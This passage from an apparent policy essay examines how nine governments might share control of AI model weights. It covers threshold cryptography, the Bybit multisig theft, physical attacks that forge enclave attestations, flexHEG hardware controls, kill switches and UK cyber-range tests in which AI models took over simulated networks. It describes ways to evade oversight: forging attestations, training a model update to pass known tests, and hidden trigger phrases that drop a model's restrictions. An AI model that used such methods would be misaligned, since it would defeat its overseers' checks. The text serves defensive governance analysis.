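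The three-party figure is closest to what keyholders would need, and *From Models to Services* (November 2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, still cites it. PUMA, the system behind that figure, assumes that the three parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. According to the survey, most tests in the field stop at models the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. Progress continues at that size, where *FuseFSS* (2026), which uses two servers, cut the delay for a large version of BERT by about a quarter compared with the previous best system of its kind.

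Adding parties slows the calculation further. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed two small models without counting network delay. Going from two parties to four raised the time from 72 to 158 milliseconds in one test and from 466 to 1,811 in another. Nine governments on four continents would also have to wait for messages to travel between them at step after step of the calculation.

Most of these figures probably understate how much computation keyholders would need. The typical homomorphic system hides a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model, but the company can read its own weights. Under shared control the weights must also stay hidden, so each multiplication takes more computation. If PUMA's five minutes grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about twelve hours per token. That extrapolation is crude, since many large models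 use only part of their weights for each token, but the true time would have to be at least a million times shorter for the model to run at a normal speed.

The gap matters most for the work the founders want done. Mythos produced about a billion tokens while finding and refining its AES attack. Generating them one after another, at five minutes per token, would take about 9,500 years. Running many copies in parallel would shorten that time, but each copy would need its own machines and its own stream of messages among the keyholders.

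So the founders would face heavy pressure to decrypt, much of it from honest motives. A government that has paid for its part of the project wants the medicines or research it was promised. If a rival outside the project is catching up, delay looks dangerous as well as expensive. The US would not need to deceive anyone to get five more consents, and the more capable the model, the more the co-keyholders would lose by refusing. After decryption, the proof would apply only to the copies still encrypted, which nobody would be using.

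Founders who wanted to avoid full decryption would probably use enclaves, the cheaper way to run a shared model, or split the model's layers among the members. Neither is as secure as Shamir's scheme. Secret-sharing the weights themselves suits a model that the founders want to keep but not use, such as one they have judged too dangerous to run or one they have set aside until they agree on its purpose.

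## The Bybit theft of 2025: valid signatures from deceived signers

Keyholders usually rely on a screen to see what they are approving. In February 2025, North Korean hackers exploited this to steal about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Any transfer out of the account needed approval from three authorised people, and the hackers deceived three of them into giving genuine signatures.

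The theft took place on 21 February. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. The FBI (2025) put it at about $1.5 billion and named North Korea as the culprit five days after the theft. Rivas and colleagues confirm that the account needed three signatures. Cyfrin's *Unpacking the $1.4 Billion Bybit Hack* reports that three of six keyholders had to sign, and that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last.

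### Counting signatures instead of combining shares

Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet. On Ethereum, this is typically a program on the network that holds currency and releases it only when at least M of N signers approve (Curvegrid, 2025). Each signer signs requests with their own complete private key. The program checks each signature against its list of signers and carries out the request if enough are valid.

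Unlike the shares in Shamir's secret sharing, the keys to a multi-signature wallet never come together, so no machine ever holds a reassembled secret that someone could copy. A signature also approves only one particular request, whereas six shares recover a key that will decrypt the weights for any purpose. However, signatures have only computational security, and they belong to the public-key methods where Green expects AI to make the most progress. The threshold is also weaker than in Shamir's scheme, where it follows from the degree of a curve. A multi-signature wallet relies on a program to enforce the threshold, and anyone who can replace the program can remove it.

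A nine-country project could well use both, with secret sharing for the stored weights and signatures for decisions such as deploying or updating a model.

### What the signers saw

Bybit's signers reviewed each transfer on a website run by Safe, the wallet's supplier. They then confirmed it on a hardware wallet, a device that keeps the private key off the computer.

The attackers first broke into Bybit's supplier, Safe. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that Safe and the security firm Mandiant traced the break-in to the compromise of a developer's laptop on 4 February. The developer was one of very few people at Safe with a high level of access. The attackers used that access to alter the code that Safe's website sent to visitors' browsers, and the altered code worked normally for everyone except Bybit.

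On 21 February the signers opened what looked like a routine transfer. Zhou said afterwards, in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*, that all of them had seen the correct address on the screen. But their devices had received a different request, which moved no money and replaced the program containing the wallet's rules with one the attackers had written. The attackers could then empty the wallet without anyone else's approval.

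So the signers abolished the threshold while they thought they were using it. This was possible because three signatures were enough both to move money and to change the rules. A shared AI project could reduce this risk by requiring more approvals to change the rules than to conduct routine business, and by using a procedure for rule changes that nobody could mistake for the routine one. MacAskill's draft treaty does the opposite, since it doesn't require a separate count of founding members for amendments.

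The signers had one chance to notice the deception, on the screens of their hardware wallets. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what these might have displayed. On some models the real and false requests would have differed slightly, but only in long strings of characters that few people can read. Other models would have shown too little to check. Bybit had also approved a legitimate request of the same unusual type on 14 January, so even a signer who noticed the type might have let it pass. Rivas and colleagues still think that a careful review could have prevented the theft, whereas Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes the change as nearly impossible for most users to detect. Bybit's three signers had good reason to be careful, because they were approving a transfer from an account worth over a billion dollars, but none of them stopped it.

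### What held and what failed

On the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that it thought the attackers had broken into several signers' devices. Forensic reports corrected this within a week. Bybit (2025) announced that two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign of a break-in on Bybit's systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported no known flaw in the wallet program or in Safe's source code.

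| Part of the system | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature mathematics | Held. Nobody forged a signature |
| Signers' private keys | Held. Nobody needed to steal them |
| Wallet program | Held. It counted three valid signatures and carried out the signed request |
| Safe's source code | Held, but browsers received an altered version |
| Safe's website as delivered | Failed. It displayed one request and sent another for signing |
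| Signers' own check | Failed. They had no readable account of the request from any other source |

Rivas and colleagues do criticise the wallet's design, which allowed almost any operation although Bybit mostly needed simple transfers. A program limited to such transfers would have produced requests that a device could display in plain terms, and it could not have carried out the request the attackers substituted.

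Bybit's shared control failed because the signers were not signing what they saw. A threshold only counts approvals, and an approval protects the group only if the signer can independently check what it is for. Bybit's signers never agreed to give up the wallet, whereas a keyholder persuaded by a partner at least knows what they have agreed to.

### One supplier, three signers

Three signers are safer than one only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being deceived about a given request, independently of the others. The chance that all three are deceived is then one in a million. But if they all use the same website, and an attacker has a 1% chance of taking it over, all three will be deceived together about one time in a hundred, or 10,000 times as often. Requiring six signers instead of three would hardly reduce the risk of this.

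Bybit's signers all used the same website. According to Dfns, a company that sells wallet technology, they also used the same make of hardware wallet, so a request that was unreadable to one signer would have been unreadable to all of them.

In the nine-country project, if one supplier provides the approval software for five of the eight founders other than the US, the US could decrypt the weights by controlling that supplier. If no supplier serves more than four, the US would have to compromise at least two. Any four governments can block decryption by refusing, but four careful governments are enough only if none of their checks fails. If the other four sign whatever appears on their screens, the US needs only one more signature and could target the careful government with the weakest check. The founders would therefore want six or seven governments checking properly, so that one or two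 failures do no harm.

They would also need to ask who writes the software. The US, as the project's day-to-day manager, would probably build the approval system along with everything else. The leading party would then be the common supplier and would not need to break into anything.

### Approving a model update

Suppose the US proposes an update to the shared model and describes it as a repair to a safety mechanism. The update is a file of up to a trillion numbers, and at least five other governments have to approve it.

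The governments can solve the problem Bybit's signers had. Each government calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number, and signs that hash. If each uses its own software and its own copy of the file, and the machines that install the update reject any file with a different hash, nobody can swap the file after the vote.

The fingerprint does not show what the update will do. At Bybit, an expert with the real request and enough time could have worked out its effect, because it was a short instruction to a known program. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way to find out whose interests the model will favour, or whether a certain phrase will make it drop its restrictions. The governments would have to test the updated model, and tests cover only some of the situations it will meet. If the US knows the tests in advance, it can train the update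 to pass them. Secret tests would help, but whoever writes them would have to anticipate tricks by a party with far better AI.

The leading party's own AI may be the best tool for inspecting the update. Co-keyholders who relied on it would get both the update and the assessment of it from the same source, much as Bybit's signers did with their transfer. A weaker AI they had built themselves might be a better choice for the inspection, even if it missed more unintentional errors.

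### Independent checks and delays

Check Point Research concluded from the theft that several independent channels should validate each transaction, to guard against deceptive screens. One such channel is a separate display that describes the request in words. Trail of Bits wants wallet makers to adopt a common standard for these descriptions, so that devices can show complicated requests in words instead of code.

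Signers can also check requests with software by a different author. *Safe Tx Hash Verifier for Mitigating UI Spoofing Risk* presents a tool that calculates a request's fingerprint entirely offline, without contacting Safe. The signer compares the result with the fingerprint on the hardware wallet. Cyfrin teaches a similar method and tells signers to trust only the device's screen. If a signer at Bybit had made this comparison, it would probably have exposed the false request. But signers would have to compare long strings of characters for every transfer, and Rivas and colleagues warn that designers should expect people to sign without looking. Governments would approve far fewer requests than an exchange does, so they could assign dedicated staff to check them.

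Reproducible builds let outsiders check that users are receiving the program that reviewers read. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file. In the Bybit theft, the code delivered to users had been altered, although the source code was clean. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that public web archives had saved both a clean and an altered copy of the website's code on 19 February. An automatic comparison could have detected the change two days before the theft.

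For a model, the equivalent would be to give all keyholders the training data and program and let them repeat the training. Governments could afford this for a small update, but repeating a full training run would cost each of them about as much as the original run. Chips working in parallel also often produce slightly different numbers on each run, so the engineers would have to prevent this or agree on how much difference to accept.

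Delays give people time to notice a mistake, and a theft in April 2026 suggests what can happen without them. Drift, a trading platform, had a five-member Security Council, and any two members could act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, attackers tricked two members into signing requests in advance that transferred control of the platform, and those signatures never expired. Halborn, a security firm, found that Drift had abolished its waiting periods a few days before the attackers used the signatures. The attackers made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes and took about $285 million. Halborn thinks that with a delay the council could have detected and reversed the requests. Nobody can know whether it would have, and a delay is useless if no one checks the requests during it. Keyholders could easily require a waiting period before any major request takes effect and an expiry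 date on every approval.

For model weights, the waiting period has to come before decryption, because no one can freeze a copied file. Stolen money can sometimes be frozen. After the Binance theft of October 2026, the exchange's partners froze close to $3 billion of it within a day.

### What changed after the theft

Safe rebuilt its systems and replaced all its credentials. It also began checking that each signature matches the request it accompanies. Rivas and colleagues tested this and found that the server now rejects a mismatch. The check is a real but narrow improvement, since an attacker who controls the website can still change what signers see.

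A later product, Safenet, is meant to make signers rely less on what their screens show. In the trial version, according to Bankless, six outside validators check each transaction before any money can move, and they block the kind of operation that the Bybit attackers used. Bankless presents this as a defence that would have stopped the theft. That is plausible, but it is based on the design, not on a record of attacks prevented. One of the six validators is Safe Labs, so the supplier is partly checking itself. Bybit announced its own changes, including security audits and stronger wallets, in *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* (2025).

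The wider industry has remained vulnerable. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, and the FBI blamed the same North Korean campaign. *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that they reached the company's internal signing service through its engineers' computers. Binance found no evidence that any private key had leaked (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). As at Bybit, the attackers apparently misused the system that signs with the keys rather than stealing the keys themselves. Binance used a different system from Bybit's, so the theft doesn't show whether Safe's repairs work.

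### From outside thieves to a leading keyholder

North Korea's hackers held no key to Bybit's wallet and had no known AI far ahead of everyone else's. They still obtained the three required signatures within 17 days of breaking into one laptop. A leading keyholder would start from a much better position, because it could propose requests openly, would know how its partners check them, and might have written their software. An AI that is good at finding software flaws would help it further. A party may therefore need only a modest lead to deceive its co-keyholders, if they can check as little as Bybit's signers could.

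The case also has limits as evidence. One theft, however large, gives no failure rate, because wallets that work properly rarely make the news. And nine governments guarding a single model could spend far more on each approval than an exchange that moves money all the time.

A keyholder also has more to lose than a thief. North Korea had no relationship with Bybit to protect, but the US would still want its partners' chips, money and cooperation, at least for a while. The risk of losing these would restrain the US only if its partners would find out about the deception. Bybit knew about the theft at once because the money was gone. A government tricked into decrypting the weights would still have its key share and its encrypted file, so it might not notice for years.

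## Secure hardware: the enclave attacks of 2025 and proposed tamper-resistant AI chips

A chip can decrypt the weights inside an enclave, hidden from the machine's owner, and compute with them as usual at close to normal speed. Enforcing the threshold then depends on hardware that an outside company designed and that one of the keyholders may have in its own building.

### How an enclave would run a shared model

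Suppose the nine founders have encrypted the weights and split the key six-of-nine. They could start the model in five steps:

1. The founders agree on a program that runs the model, answers requests and never outputs the weights. Each founder calculates the program's hash.
2. The data centre loads the program into an enclave.
3. The chip measures what it has loaded and signs a statement of the result, called an attestation.
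4. Each founder checks the signature and compares the measurement with its own hash. If they match, it sends its share through an encrypted channel that only the enclave can read.
5. Once six shares have arrived, the enclave reassembles the key, decrypts the weights and starts work.

If the enclave keeps the key only in working memory, switching the enclave off erases the key, and restarting it requires six consents again. If its program shut itself down every thirty days, the founders would vote each time on whether to continue.

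A large model needs many chips, so the protection has to cover more than one processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this is done now. The server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, encrypts the program's memory. The Nvidia AI chips start in a protected state, and the links between all of them carry only encrypted data. The AI chips release their keys for these links only after the whole system passes attestation. According to Nvidia, this works for up to eight Blackwell chips in one group. A model that needs sixty-four chips would have to run across several such groups, and the founders would need to protect the connections between the groups as well.

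### The manufacturer and the host as unlisted keyholders

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the key that signs it. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture, and its service compares the chip's report with a list of approved values. The main processor adds its own report, which Intel or AMD vouches for. A founder who accepts these reports trusts the companies to certify only genuine chips and to write firmware (the chip's built-in software) that measures programs accurately.

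Outsiders can check little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how Nvidia's system works from scattered disclosures, because only one component has published source code. It offers only reasoned guesses about some of the others.

So the arrangement also depends on the manufacturer, which isn't listed as a party. If it certified a fake enclave, six founders could follow every rule and still send their shares to a machine that copies them. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and a US government that wanted the weights could try to compel their help. The treaty gives the US one of the nine shares, but influence over these companies might make up for the other five it needs.

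The data centre's host is another unlisted party. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, explains that chip designers have made enclaves fast partly by giving up resistance to physical attack, so users must trust the cloud provider to guard the hardware.

Attestation also shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the standard way of connecting to an enclave. An attacker could redirect a connection so that the user verified a genuine enclave but encrypted the data for a different, compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. An attacker could divert a founder's share to a compromised machine in the same way.

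### The OpenMined trial

A small trial has shown that two parties can share control of a model through an enclave (Beers and Toner, 2025, *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for studying private data, ran it with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to put them to the model. The institute never received the weights, and Anthropic could read the code but never saw the questions. The enclave produced certificates showing that it had run only code that both sides had approved, in effect a two-of-two threshold on running the model.

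The evaluation took less than two hours once the model and the questions were in the enclave. In that time, the system for computing on encrypted data that Kanpak and Unat tested on GPT-2 small would have processed one prompt and generated only four tokens.

The model in the trial was also GPT-2, and the questions came from a public dataset, so neither side had anything to lose and nobody involved had a reason to attack the enclave. The trial tested whether the parties could agree on a computation and carry it out. Beers and Toner conclude that the basic research problems are solved and that the largest models now need "significant engineering work". Three sets of results from autumn 2025 make that conclusion look optimistic when the host might be an opponent.

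### What failed in 2025 and 2026

The enclave attacks of 2025 are known as Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three are physical attacks that require someone to open the server and fit a device. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | What failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with the older DDR4 type of memory | Under $50 |
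| WireTap, 2025 | Secrecy on Intel SGX with DDR4, including the keys that sign attestations | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Secrecy on Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory. Forged Intel attestations, which also undermined Nvidia's | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop, 2026 | Integrity on the same Intel and AMD products with DDR5. Forged attestations on Intel TDX | $159 in parts |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the manufacturers' names for their enclave technologies. Integrity means that nobody can alter protected data unnoticed. The costs for the two DDR4 attacks come from The Hacker News (2025).

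TEE.fail matters most for AI because it reached the hardware that protects models. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took signing keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them produce valid attestations for unprotected programs. They also ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's checks with an attestation from a different computer. They didn't need to break into the Nvidia chip because Nvidia's system relies on the processor beside it. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but the team built theirs from second-hand parts. When the results came out, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

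The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM fall outside the protection it offers, citing its own 2021 publication, but noted that an optional mode on newer processors gives some additional protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains this position. AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

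This is a reasonable answer for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, whose staff have little reason to tamper with them, but it does not help eight governments whose main worry is the host. Intel advises users to find out who physically controls the machines they are trusting, but the founders of the nine-country project would already know that the host does.

The manufacturers have repaired what they could. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates in December 2025 against a different physical attack, even though that attack was also outside the protection AMD claims to offer. In April 2026 researchers published Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations on AMD machines without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware notes that the weakness involved start-up software that AMD's security model treats as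 untrusted. AMD issued firmware fixes for Fabricked too. The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to remove. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how existing processors encrypt memory, so fixing it requires new chips.

The DDRop attack suggests that the problem persists. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker needs physical access to the server only once, to install a device, which takes minutes, and can do everything else in software. Attackers could read another user's protected memory only in Intel's default mode, but even in the stronger mode they could disguise their own program as a trusted one. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects on AMD were more limited, that no simple software patch is possible, and that both companies again consider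 the attack outside their security models. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

### Why forged attestation is the worst case

An attacker who can read an enclave's memory has to wait until the keyholders unlock the model there, but one who can forge an attestation can trick them into unlocking it. Like Bybit's signers, six founders would be deceived by a request that looked legitimate. They would receive a valid signature and the correct measurement, and would send their shares to a program that keeps them.

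Chuang and colleagues could use a signing key from one genuine Intel processor to sign false reports on any other. A forger therefore does not need one of the project's machines. A party that wanted the weights could buy a server of the right type and work on it in private.

Keyholders can prevent this by accepting only particular processors. Since the TEE.fail disclosure, several blockchain projects have begun checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or keeping lists of approved processors. The founders could register every processor when they install it and send shares only to those processors. An outsider with a second-hand server would then receive no shares. But a location check protects only against people outside the building, and half the registered processors would be in the United States. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that an attacker might reach a server through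 dishonest staff, tampering during delivery, or access compelled by law enforcement or a government.

Attestations rely on digital signatures, so AI-assisted codebreaking could eventually let an attacker forge them without physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cryptography built into hardware can't be changed, so if someone breaks it, owners have to replace the chips. It also concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research before governments can rely on them to enforce rules.

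### FlexHEG: a rule-checker in a sealed box

Enclave makers have been selling to customers who want speed and trust their cloud provider, whereas flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are proposed for parties that do not trust whoever holds the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe two main components of flexHEG in *Part II* of a three-part report for ARIA, a British government research agency.

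The guarantee processor is a small chip that monitors the AI chip, checks its work against a set of rules and can stop it. It might count the operations in a training run and halt the run at an agreed limit, such as MacAskill's cap of 10^27 FLOP on training outside the project. The design would be open to inspection, and the processor could confirm, without revealing the model, that a developer had kept to the rules.

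The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them against physical tampering. In the weaker version, tampering leaves traces that an inspector can find, which is enough to deter a party that wants to cheat in secret. Traces won't deter a party willing to cheat openly, so a stronger version would permanently disable the AI chip before an intruder could bypass the rules or extract the secret keys.

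The chips accept new rules only if enough stakeholders from a fixed list approve them, so in the nine-country project the hardware could enforce the treaty's voting rules. Different changes can require different numbers of approvals. For example, the founders could require six to deploy a model and eight to change the voting rules. That would remove the weakness that Bybit's attackers exploited.

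Updates can also change which later updates the chips will accept. The founders could adopt a restriction and remove every procedure for lifting it. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) includes such one-way rules, or ratchets, among the options. A ratchet protects keyholders against their own later decisions. If a ban on further training can't be lifted even when every keyholder consents, a more persuasive partner has nothing to gain by seeking their consent.

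Mistakes would be equally permanent, though, and MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions before 2045. A ratchet with an expiry date might satisfy both aims. The chips would need a clock that the host cannot move forward, and Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping among their requirements.

### How long flexHEG would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They estimate that the most secure version, which manufacturers would build into the chips, would take much longer. As a rough guess, changing all the leading designs might take one to four years. The older chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier work. If a manufacturer seriously started in January 2027, flexHEG would displace other chips 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between the autumn of 2030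 and the end of 2034.

There are faster versions, with weaker protection:

| Version | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the chip | Best security and access to data | Years of work, and the manufacturer has to help |
| Added to existing chips, for example by replacing the network card | Outside companies may be able to do it | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| New firmware on existing chips | Among the quickest to deploy | Depends on the limited physical protection the chips already have |

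Nvidia may be reluctant to cooperate. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company urged US policymakers to drop proposals to put tracking or disabling features in chips, calling such features a gift to hackers.

The enclosure is probably the hardest part to get right. Engineers can check the logic of a processor or a program mathematically, but Aarne and Petrie describe hardware security as a less established science with no comparable way to prove that a design works. They expect existing commercial products to fall short, partly because chip companies are in a hurry and buyers can't judge security well. The attacks published some months later, in autumn 2025, fit that expectation.

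Suspicious governments may also fear a hidden flaw in a shared design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One solution is for rival groups of countries to build the enclosures around each other's chips. The eight other founders would make the enclosures for American data centres, and the US would make the ones for theirs. Several of the eight are members because of their chip industries, so they could probably build the enclosures. Guarantee processors would need a different solution, because whoever designed one could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other side's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each group, which lock the device if their results differ.

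The exchange of enclosures works best between equals. If the US has far better AI for engineering, it may be able to open the enclosures the eight have built, but not vice versa. This problem gets worse over time, because an enclosure installed in 2031 has to resist the methods of 2038, and its makers can't improve it remotely.

### When the leading party hosts half the machines

In the nine-country project, the US would have the machines, staff and electricity supply for half the computing power. It would also have years of private access, whereas DDRop assumes one short visit.

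Today's enclaves would probably not keep the weights from a leading party that hosts the hardware. University teams broke them with equipment that cost less than a laptop, and the leading party in this scenario has a state's budget and a more capable AI. The co-keyholders might never find out that the weights had been copied. In the DDRop experiments, researchers copied a protected program's memory, and the program kept running with its attestation unchanged.

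A good flexHEG enclosure would make the attack slower and easier to notice, but how much that helps depends on what the US wants. Suppose that each attempt to open an enclosure succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise destroys the chip. To free 10,000 chips for a forbidden training run, the US would have to destroy about a million, which nobody could overlook. But if every chip contains the key to the weights, the US needs only one success and would destroy about a hundred chips to get it. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, where accidental triggering destroys 1% a year, that would raise the year's losses from 1,000 to 1,100, an increase the other founders could easily put down to bad luck.

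Cutting the American share of the machines from half to a tenth would therefore do little to stop the US from stealing the weights, but it would leave the US with fewer chips to run them on.

The founders could make theft harder by running the model only outside the US, although the US would then have less reason to join. To steal the model, the US would have to recruit somebody inside a foreign data centre or tamper with equipment on its way there. Alternatively, the founders could keep some of the model's layers outside the US at all times. Even if the US opened every machine in its territory, it would still have to steal or rebuild the missing layers. Every token would require a message across an ocean and back, which is slow but far quicker than computing on shares.

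Inspectors would also help if they lived on site. Quarterly visits are no use against a device that takes minutes to install, so someone from another founding country would have to be present whenever staff open a server. If the US openly took over the data centres, it would send the inspectors home, so the co-keyholders would at least know about the takeover.

### What kill switches add

A kill switch disables the machines and does not have to keep anything secret, so it can still be useful after the US has broken an enclave or expelled the inspectors.

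A shutdown switch that waits for a signal is easy to defeat, because the host can cut the cable. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission are safer. Petrie and Aarne describe a simple version in which new firmware makes a chip occasionally request authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. The nine founders could instead require six of their signatures for each renewal. Any four of them could then shut down the American data centres by withholding their signatures. If the host cut the cable, the chips would also stop, because no renewals could reach them.

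The longer each permit lasts, the more a defector gains. With thirty-day permits, the US could use the machines for up to a month after seizing them, which may be a long time if AI research is moving fast. One-day permits would cut that to a day, but a broken cable or a dispute between ministries could then stop the whole project.

The firmware version is also weak because chips with secure start-up run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an American manufacturer could sign replacement firmware that doesn't require permission. A guarantee processor that accepts changes only from a quorum would prevent this, provided its enclosure resisted tampering.

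Kill switches can also help the defector, because every founder's leader, including the American president, would have access to them. Once the US had copied the weights, it could switch off the half of the machines in other countries and widen its lead in an afternoon. Finnveden's milder version, which lets each member switch off only its own chips, avoids this danger. So do permits that need six signatures, because the US can't withhold them alone.

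If the eight act in time, they can stop the US from using the project's chips on its own soil. But the US could still run a stolen copy of the weights on the many American chips that were never part of the project, which the eight's switches couldn't disable.

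## AI as a security engineer: what the 2026 tests and incidents show

The enclave attacks required someone to physically open a server, so they mainly help whoever owns the building. A leading party would have to reach computers in other countries to collect its partners' shares, most likely over a network. In April 2026, an AI model completed a long simulated attack on a company network for the first time in British government tests. By December, two newer models could take over a much better protected network.

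### The Last Ones

The tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the OpenMined trial under its old name, the AI Safety Institute. Many of its hacking tests are self-contained tasks that each require a particular skill. Real attackers must link dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

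AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the gains were not limited to one developer's models.

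The conditions were easy because the models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. A government would presumably have stronger defenses around its share of a very powerful AI.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger protections than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The goal was administrative control of the research systems, so Zero Energy is the closest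 of these tests to an attack on a keyholder's vault.

The OpenAI models GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the exact counts for the two Astra models.

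| Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run of all took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a government's own testers can be that wrong, co-keyholders should probably not rely on anyone's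 forecast of when their defences will become inadequate.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind it hadn't seen before. But some of the conditions still favoured the attacker:

- No human or AI team was watching for intruders, although automated protection software was running.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
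- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though still no login.
- OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

The last condition is realistic for shared control, since a leading party is unlikely to keep safeguards that stop it from doing what it wants. The setup error is a bigger problem because it let the models skip part of the work of getting into the network. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

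Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He said in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that it also isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. A co-keyholder with well-configured software but no one monitoring it should therefore expect to lose to a model of this kind. It is still unknown how a co-keyholder with good monitoring would do.

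### Doubling times

AISI measures the pace of progress with time horizons. It estimates how long each of its narrower tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. At that rate, models can handle tasks about six times as long each year, rather than about three times. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the software tests of METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

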